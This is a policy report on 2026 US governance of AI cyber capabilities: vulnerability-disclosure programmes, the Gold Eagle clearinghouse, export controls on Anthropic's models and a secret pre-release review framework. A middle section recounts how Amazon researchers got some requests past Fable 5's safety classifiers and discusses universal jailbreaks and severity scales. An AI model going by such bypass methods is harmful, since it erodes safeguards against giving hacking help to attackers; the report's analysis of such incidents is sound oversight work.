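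By June 2, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The number repaired may be much lower. In April, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's own team had found. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing after working for several weeks with its partners, the US government and others. In October, it moved the project's members into a broader programme that has three levels of access and also covers newer models.

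OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. CyberScoop reported that it had three levels at first: the standard GPT-5.5 for general work, a version for security professionals doing defensive tasks such as checking repairs, and a preview of the most capable version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under tighter controls. OpenAI later gave approved defenders the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the standard model. The gap is small, so defenders may have gained more from fewer refusals than from the model's extra skill.

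Anthropic kept an entire model off the market, while OpenAI sold the basic model widely and restricted access to versions with fewer limits. OpenAI's approach gets a useful product to more people but depends more on the safeguards working. GPT-5.5 soon completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks, which shows that a head start can be short.

On August 10, OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two levels and introduced a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. State and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply. The subsidy could help a city protect its water system, but it doesn't give national officials new information about what OpenAI's models can do.

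In both programmes, a private company decides who can start fixing flaws first. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be better placed to run this work.

### Why a flaw is a different kind of secret

If Anthropic announces that its model took over ten programs, attackers learn that such a model exists, but if it publishes the ten flaws, they can use them the same day. Anthropic can't remove this danger by changing its model, because only each program's maintainers can issue an official fix. The maintainers need full details, which everyone else should ideally learn only after the fix.

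Telling the government first can also be unsafe. An intelligence agency can use an unrepaired flaw to get into a foreign government's computers, but only until the software's maker fixes it. The NSA spies on foreign computers and helps protect American ones, so it can have reasons both to keep a flaw secret and to get it fixed. The US government weighs these interests through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Test scores rarely create this conflict, because an agency can learn from them that a model is dangerous without gaining a new way into anyone's computer.

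Security researchers usually use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and any details come out only after the repair, as with the weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI found in 2025. Finders often set a deadline so that makers can't ignore them. In the United States, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can act as a go-between and accepts anonymous reports, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. In July 2026, CISA published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide written with the NSA and with British, Dutch and Japanese bodies.

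Anthropic allows at most 90 days plus another 45 between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so a flaw it reported on April 7 would become public by August 20. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports the flaw, and its experts check the most serious flaws before reporting them so that they don't flood maintainers with bad reports. If a flaw waits three months for that check, it could stay secret for more than seven months after the model finds it. During that time, Anthropic has to protect the details from theft, and somebody else may find the flaw independently.

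For some flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had already written it in April. Labs could do the same with confidential test reports, so officials could later check that nobody had rewritten them.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

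On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws found with AI and coordinates repairs. It originates in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to set up the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators, under a clause quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. The announcement came twelve days after the deadline, but the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports of flaws.

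The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from CISA, its parent department and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It uses CISA's existing disclosure platform, VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) and the White House announcement describe a process with roughly these steps:

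1. A company or researcher reports a flaw found with AI.
2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and combines duplicate reports.
3. It decides which flaws need attention first.
4. It discloses the flaw to the software's maker through VINCE.
5. It sends information about repairs to federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

Gold Eagle also coordinates searches so that several organisations don't scan the same code. This could particularly help open-source maintainers, who could receive twenty reports of a single flaw if twenty companies scanned their program with similar models. The same flaw may also exist in hundreds of commercial products whose makers don't realise they depend on that program. After attackers began exploiting a flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and repairing the affected software.

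The clearinghouse can't order a company to fix anything, and it doesn't replace the channels for reporting ordinary flaws or actual break-ins. CISA also planned to launch a replacement for VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on September 17 and to require it for all flaw reports to the agency after November 17, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

Gold Eagle also gives the government less information about AI models than it might seem to. A lab could report every flaw its model found without mentioning that the model could build exploits by itself. A sudden surge in reports from one lab would suggest that something had changed, but officials would still need to test the model or see the lab's results to understand what.

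### Will companies use it, and can it cope?

Sceptics doubt that the government can run such a large operation. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said its promises were overblown and raised concerns about funding, leadership and coordination. But they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

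The White House says the programme relies on existing federal authorities and resources, but some of those resources have been shrinking. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information on attacks, said CISA now issues fewer alerts. NIST adds context to only some of the vulnerabilities in its database. Daniel blamed both changes on lower staffing and funding. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported his comments and also said the White House had sought deeper cuts to CISA.

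Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who co-wrote international standards on handling and disclosing vulnerabilities, thinks the main bottleneck is repairing flaws. AI already produces reports faster than people can check them and issue fixes, so a clearinghouse that only collects more reports would make matters worse. She thinks one that removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected could help.

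She also warns that a store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target. Her warning is harder to dismiss because CISA left the keys to some of its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting the details of a flaw once the software's maker has received them, and by keeping the most serious flaws out of any shared database. In its announcement, the White House didn't explain how the government will protect the reports or whether intelligence agencies may use them before the makers issue repairs.

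A more basic objection is that the government shouldn't run a clearinghouse at all. In June, the Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warned that one could lead to groupthink, give favoured companies too much influence and let the state see more of their private technology. It recommended decentralised disclosure under common standards, with Glasswing as a model. But Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, so Glasswing is less decentralised than this suggests. Glasswing also can't spot duplicates among flaws found by companies that don't share their reports with Anthropic or its partners.

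The administration responds that so many flaws now come in that somebody has to sort them. The official on the July call described the increase as a "step function change". At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". This is a good argument for some kind of central sorting, and the problem with duplicates supports it, but it doesn't address the worry about theft, which grows with the number of flaws held in one place.

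### The law that protects companies when they share

A company that reports a flaw may worry that the report will help a regulator or customer build a case against it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer raised this concern about banks using Gold Eagle. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* also reported doubts that companies would contribute when they knew so little about how the government would protect them.

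The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main protection. An official told The Record that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It also protects the confidentiality of what they share and limits how regulators can use it. The Act covers defensive measures too, which matters because Gold Eagle passes on repairs as well as flaws.

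The Act's definitions include security vulnerabilities, so a report of a flaw in OpenBSD would probably qualify for protection. A lab's finding that its model can write exploits seems much less likely to qualify, because it is information about the model. The protection covers the act of sharing, so it wouldn't necessarily help a bank that reported a flaw, left it unfixed for a year and then lost its customers' data.

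The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions with gaps between them. One Senate bill would have retroactively protected companies that shared information during a lapse, which suggests that they faced a real risk. The Act was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, less than three months after Gold Eagle's launch.

The Act did not lapse then, because a temporary funding bill moved its expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It was therefore still in force in early December.

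The administration and members of both parties support a longer renewal. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked one because he wants the law to also stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The extension is in the House version of that bill but not the Senate version.

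If the Act lapses, Gold Eagle could still promise confidentiality by contract. But a contract between a company and the Treasury can't stop a customer from suing or exempt competitors from antitrust law. Daniel has seen little change in how much companies share under the short extensions, although he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This may matter more for Gold Eagle than for older networks, because Gold Eagle needs to attract companies that have never shared such information. Daniel would like Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a few years and use that time to update its definitions for AI.

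## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Gold Eagle relies on companies choosing to tell the government what they find. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration responded to one such report by putting export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. President Trump had signed the order behind Gold Eagle ten days earlier. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide that evening, and the controls lasted 18 days.

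### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

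Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the finding then reached the government almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's best models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

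Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. According to other accounts, including The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, the 90 minutes began with the letter. If the Anthropic source is right, officials issued the ultimatum about four hours before the legal order. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

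Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to the models anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, since a French engineer in Chicago, for example, may have an American address, employer and bank card. The letter did not order a shutdown, but the company could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by cutting off all users.

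Many customers also used the models through their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for such companies, warned that an internal tool could automatically send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the shutdown an example of what can happen with "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

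### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Under US law, a company can export something without sending it abroad. If an American chip maker shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without public notice or comment. The Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

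The letter cited two legal authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern. But the regulation is a poor fit for an order that also covered ordinary users in countries such as Canada, and the firm says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent.

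Under the first authority, the Act requires the department to follow an interagency and public notice process before it controls an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had done so.

Even if Commerce could control the models, it still had to show that using one over the internet counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

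The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Controlling the weights would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the problem.

The case for controlling the models' answers is weaker but still arguable. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which could cover an answer containing a working cyberattack. However, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, Lutnick's letter named the models, not any type of answer. The letter also didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone develop.

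Controlling all access is the hardest to justify. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control remote use. This suggests many lawmakers thought the department didn't already have that power.

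The government could reply that access does give away technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of this practice, called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished software as a deemed export. The comparison is good, although it is somewhat weaker if distillation works much better than reconstructing source code.

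Rozenshtein called the government's legal theory "plausible", but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, later said it was on "very shaky legal ground". The department could probably defend a control on weights but would have had trouble defending a ban on every foreign user. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on them.

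### How serious was the finding?

The administration described the weakness as serious. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously led White House AI policy, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Other officials felt they had "proof" and were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

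Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that the technique revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any such technique.

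Anthropic gave a fuller account on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It disclosed, as the first statement had not, that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic also explained how someone could get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to look very innocent to get through. The company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. Anthropic said Amazon's technique got some requests within the margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests the margin was meant to protect against. The company was more worried about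 a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking help, and said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

If a much weaker model could do the same work, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. The tests are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated wasn't dangerous in itself. They are weaker evidence about what the technique could have achieved with more effort, because Amazon's researchers had only two or three days with the public model. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake. An official who saw the report on June 11, without any of these comparisons, had some reason to worry. But comparing Fable 5 with a few other models would have been quick, and the government doesn't seem to have published any such comparison.

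Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the vulnerability expert who also had doubts about Gold Eagle, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This account comes only from Anthropic, because the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing.

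Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

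This second motive, unlike the first, would explain why the controls covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to selected partners, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict it. Doubts about who those partners were would be a reason, and they also fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence.

### What Anthropic agreed to

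Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks stalled on June 16. When they resumed, co-founder Tom Brown was among the company's negotiators. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* and Mayer Brown. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

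By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked ordinary programming requests more often, and those went to an older model instead. If Anthropic was right that the technique was harmless, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful without making anyone much safer.

Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic described its own plans in more detail the same day.

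| Subject | Commitment in the letter | Anthropic's description of its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Proactively detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and monitor the main channels for reporting them around the clock |
| Sharing | Inform the government of malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test new safeguards, and send them threat reports before publication |
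| Future models | Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases | Give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help test them |

These promises go well beyond Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no general commitment to tell a government about a dangerous finding. They are also harder to abandon, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. This threat may help explain why Anthropic apparently complied in September with a White House request to withhold new models from UK AISI.

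Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what people can do with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first question. A scale like this would have given Amazon, Anthropic and the Treasury something more precise to discuss than whether the weakness was "serious". But the companies are writing the scale themselves, and the government hasn't said what score would lead it to act.

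### Does the case discourage disclosure?

A company could easily conclude from these events that telling the government anything is dangerous. Amazon reported a weakness, and within about a day Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, lost its best product. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched".

The government imposed the controls even though Anthropic had warned officials about the release, let them test the safeguards and published unusually detailed evidence of how well its models could hack. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. A lab that had measured its model less carefully, or withheld the results, might have attracted less attention.

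The administration's supporters argue instead that Anthropic got into trouble because it handled officials badly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it. The dispute over the 50 extra organisations also suggests that officials resented learning about decisions after Anthropic had made them. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before releasing it, agreed to start with a small group of approved partners, and received no such letter.

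This reading has problems too. Anthropic's side says it had no warning before that Friday that officials saw Fable 5 as a threat, and that they then gave it few details. OpenAI made its concession two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product, so its example shows that the threat of a shutdown worked, but not that an earlier briefing would have spared Anthropic the controls. Politics may also have mattered. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the controls, although Sacks denied any connection with that dispute.

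Poor communication seems a more accurate explanation, mainly because officials heard about the weakness from Amazon, and none of the published accounts has Anthropic telling them first. But briefing officials early about a release wasn't enough. Anthropic also needed to know which later findings they would consider urgent, and nobody had told it. Anthropic could have limited the damage by pausing Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI repeated Amazon's test.

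Whether a lab in this position should report a weakness depends largely on how likely someone else is to report it. Suppose a lab that reports a weakness has a 10% chance of losing its model for a few weeks, while a lab that officials catch hiding one has a 40% chance. Silence is then safer only if the chance of being caught is below 25% (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1). That chance is probably much higher for a public model like Fable 5, which Amazon got past within days, but may be close to zero for a model that a lab uses only internally. The case therefore gives labs a reason to report weaknesses in their public products but may discourage them from reporting dangers in unreleased models, which are the hardest for governments to learn about in other ways.

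Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said in its June 12 statement that this power should rest on a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it had just lost its main product, but Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay days before the letter arrived. He wanted the power to depend on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

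Such a process would have to settle questions like those the four House members asked: what evidence the department had, who had evaluated it, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade officials to lift the controls. A lab that knew the answers in advance could estimate how much it would lose by reporting a weakness.

The main argument against requiring all of this before the government acts is that it would take too long. Loveless sets out the case for stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Fable 5's hacking capabilities, waiting weeks for a hearing would have been reckless. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but end the suspension after a few days unless they showed their evidence to the company and an independent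 reviewer.

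## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

Congress hasn't passed a law like that. Since summer 2026, the Trump administration has instead reviewed some American models before release under a seven-page framework that it refuses to publish. Companies officially take part by choice. The executive order behind the framework is public, but most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources and a lawsuit.

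### The text of the executive order

President Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order in May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some AI executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary reviews could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

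The leaked May draft set a 90-day window for reviewing a new model, and the signed order cut this to 30. Officials might have struggled to keep up under the longer window. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if each review took the full window, officials would be testing about six models at a time under the draft and about two under the order, but the order would give them a third of the time for each.

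Section 3 of the order gave several agencies until August 1 to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and has a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

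The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the framework gives the final say to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is probably better at judging a model's hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that is unusually good at hacking.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements with the companies.

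Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says companies whose models have significant hacking skills should expect to have to ask the government. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a lab's staff may not have the security clearance to read them.

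Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) gives the intended sequence as government access, then a narrow release to partners, and later a broad release. News reports often described the 30 days as the period before a model's public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, reported that companies would give access "for 30 days prior to publication".

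If a lab plans to give a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1, officials could have it from September 1 under the order's text, but only from October 2 under the common misreading. The 30 days are a maximum. A lab could offer officials three days and still follow the order, which sets no minimum time for testing or minimum gap between the partners' access and the public's.

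The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on how officials use the model and whom they tell. It leaves the details to the framework, and they matter to a lab giving an intelligence agency access to its most valuable product. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or another law.

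The Congressional Research Service notes that foreign spies and criminals may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models. It also says that companies taking part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. Officials could still miss a danger if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short.

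Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The May draft had the same clause. The clause limits only how officials may read section 3. They can still use their powers under other laws, which the order expressly leaves intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline.

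### The August framework

A White House official told reporters on August 3 that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, administration staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

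The administration told them it wouldn't publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* attributed this to three unnamed sources and reported that uninvited companies remained uninformed. A second Axios article, *Inside Trump's AI framework*, gives the fullest account of the contents. It also relies on unnamed people who had attended the meetings or heard about them, so the right-hand column of the table is much less certain than the middle one.

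| Question | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
| Does it cover open models? | No mention | No |
| Who is responsible? | The NSA director determines coverage | Officials from several offices take part in the review |
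| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During a 30-day review before release |
| How does the government protect the model? | Unspecified security and confidentiality requirements | Limits on employees' access, high-security storage and detailed access logs |

The sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. Some flexibility makes sense because a fixed definition might go out of date within months, but any definition that depends on the best current model could miss serious dangers. For example, one lab might release a model that can take over a hospital's computers, and a second lab might release an equally capable one a year later. The second model may no longer be state of the art by then, but it would be just as dangerous to a hospital that hasn't fixed its software.

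The order's benchmark could solve this problem if the NSA set a fixed level of hacking ability that counts as dangerous. Outsiders don't know whether it has, or how the benchmark relates to the framework's looser definition.

Open models are a bigger gap. According to Axios, the framework leaves them out and explicitly places no restrictions on those already available. Testing before release matters most for open models because developers can't take back the weights. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over foreign developers, but it could have covered American ones. Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. These meetings don't show that Nvidia obtained the exemption.

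Axios doesn't specify whose employees lose access during the review. Limits on government staff would protect the company's secrets from leaks. Limits on the developer's own staff would also reduce the risk that someone inside the lab misuses a powerful model before officials have tested it, but they would disrupt the lab's work much more, because its engineers use new models themselves.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This avoids a problem that CAISI and UK AISI had in 2024, when they tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 without some of its planned safeguards. But officials who see only nearly finished models learn little about models a lab has been using internally for months.

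Smaller companies had a more immediate complaint, which was that they didn't know what the government expected of them. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Many companies with less advanced models may fall outside the framework, but they can't be sure without asking, and a small lab that is catching up quickly may not know when to ask.

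### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

The best-documented review took place before the framework was finished. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the June export controls on Anthropic's models, and officials had been able to preview what it could do.

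On June 24, Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day, news broke that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

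OpenAI complied and on June 26 launched a limited preview, which it said was at the government's request. In a social media post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. He had also told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day, according to Forlini (2026).

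The public therefore got the model 13 days after the partners. Altman had hoped the wait would be a couple of weeks, so the delay was not much longer than OpenAI had already accepted. It was also milder than what had happened to Anthropic, which had to withdraw models its customers were already using.

OpenAI's announcement shows that the government could hold back a launch just by asking, but it is much harder to judge whether the delay made anyone safer. Officials may have found weaknesses that OpenAI then repaired, and the partners may have used the model to fix flaws in their own software. But the administration hasn't published what it tested, what it found or why it was satisfied by July 8. CAISI could have published some of this, but officials had told it to stop issuing public reports.

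Google said on July 21 that it had also given government officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reported.

### Who gets a model early

When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it described its partners as a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI merely told officials who the partners were. Executive Order 14409 has companies and the government choose partners together, which gives officials a larger role. The administration's records suggest that officials approve the names.

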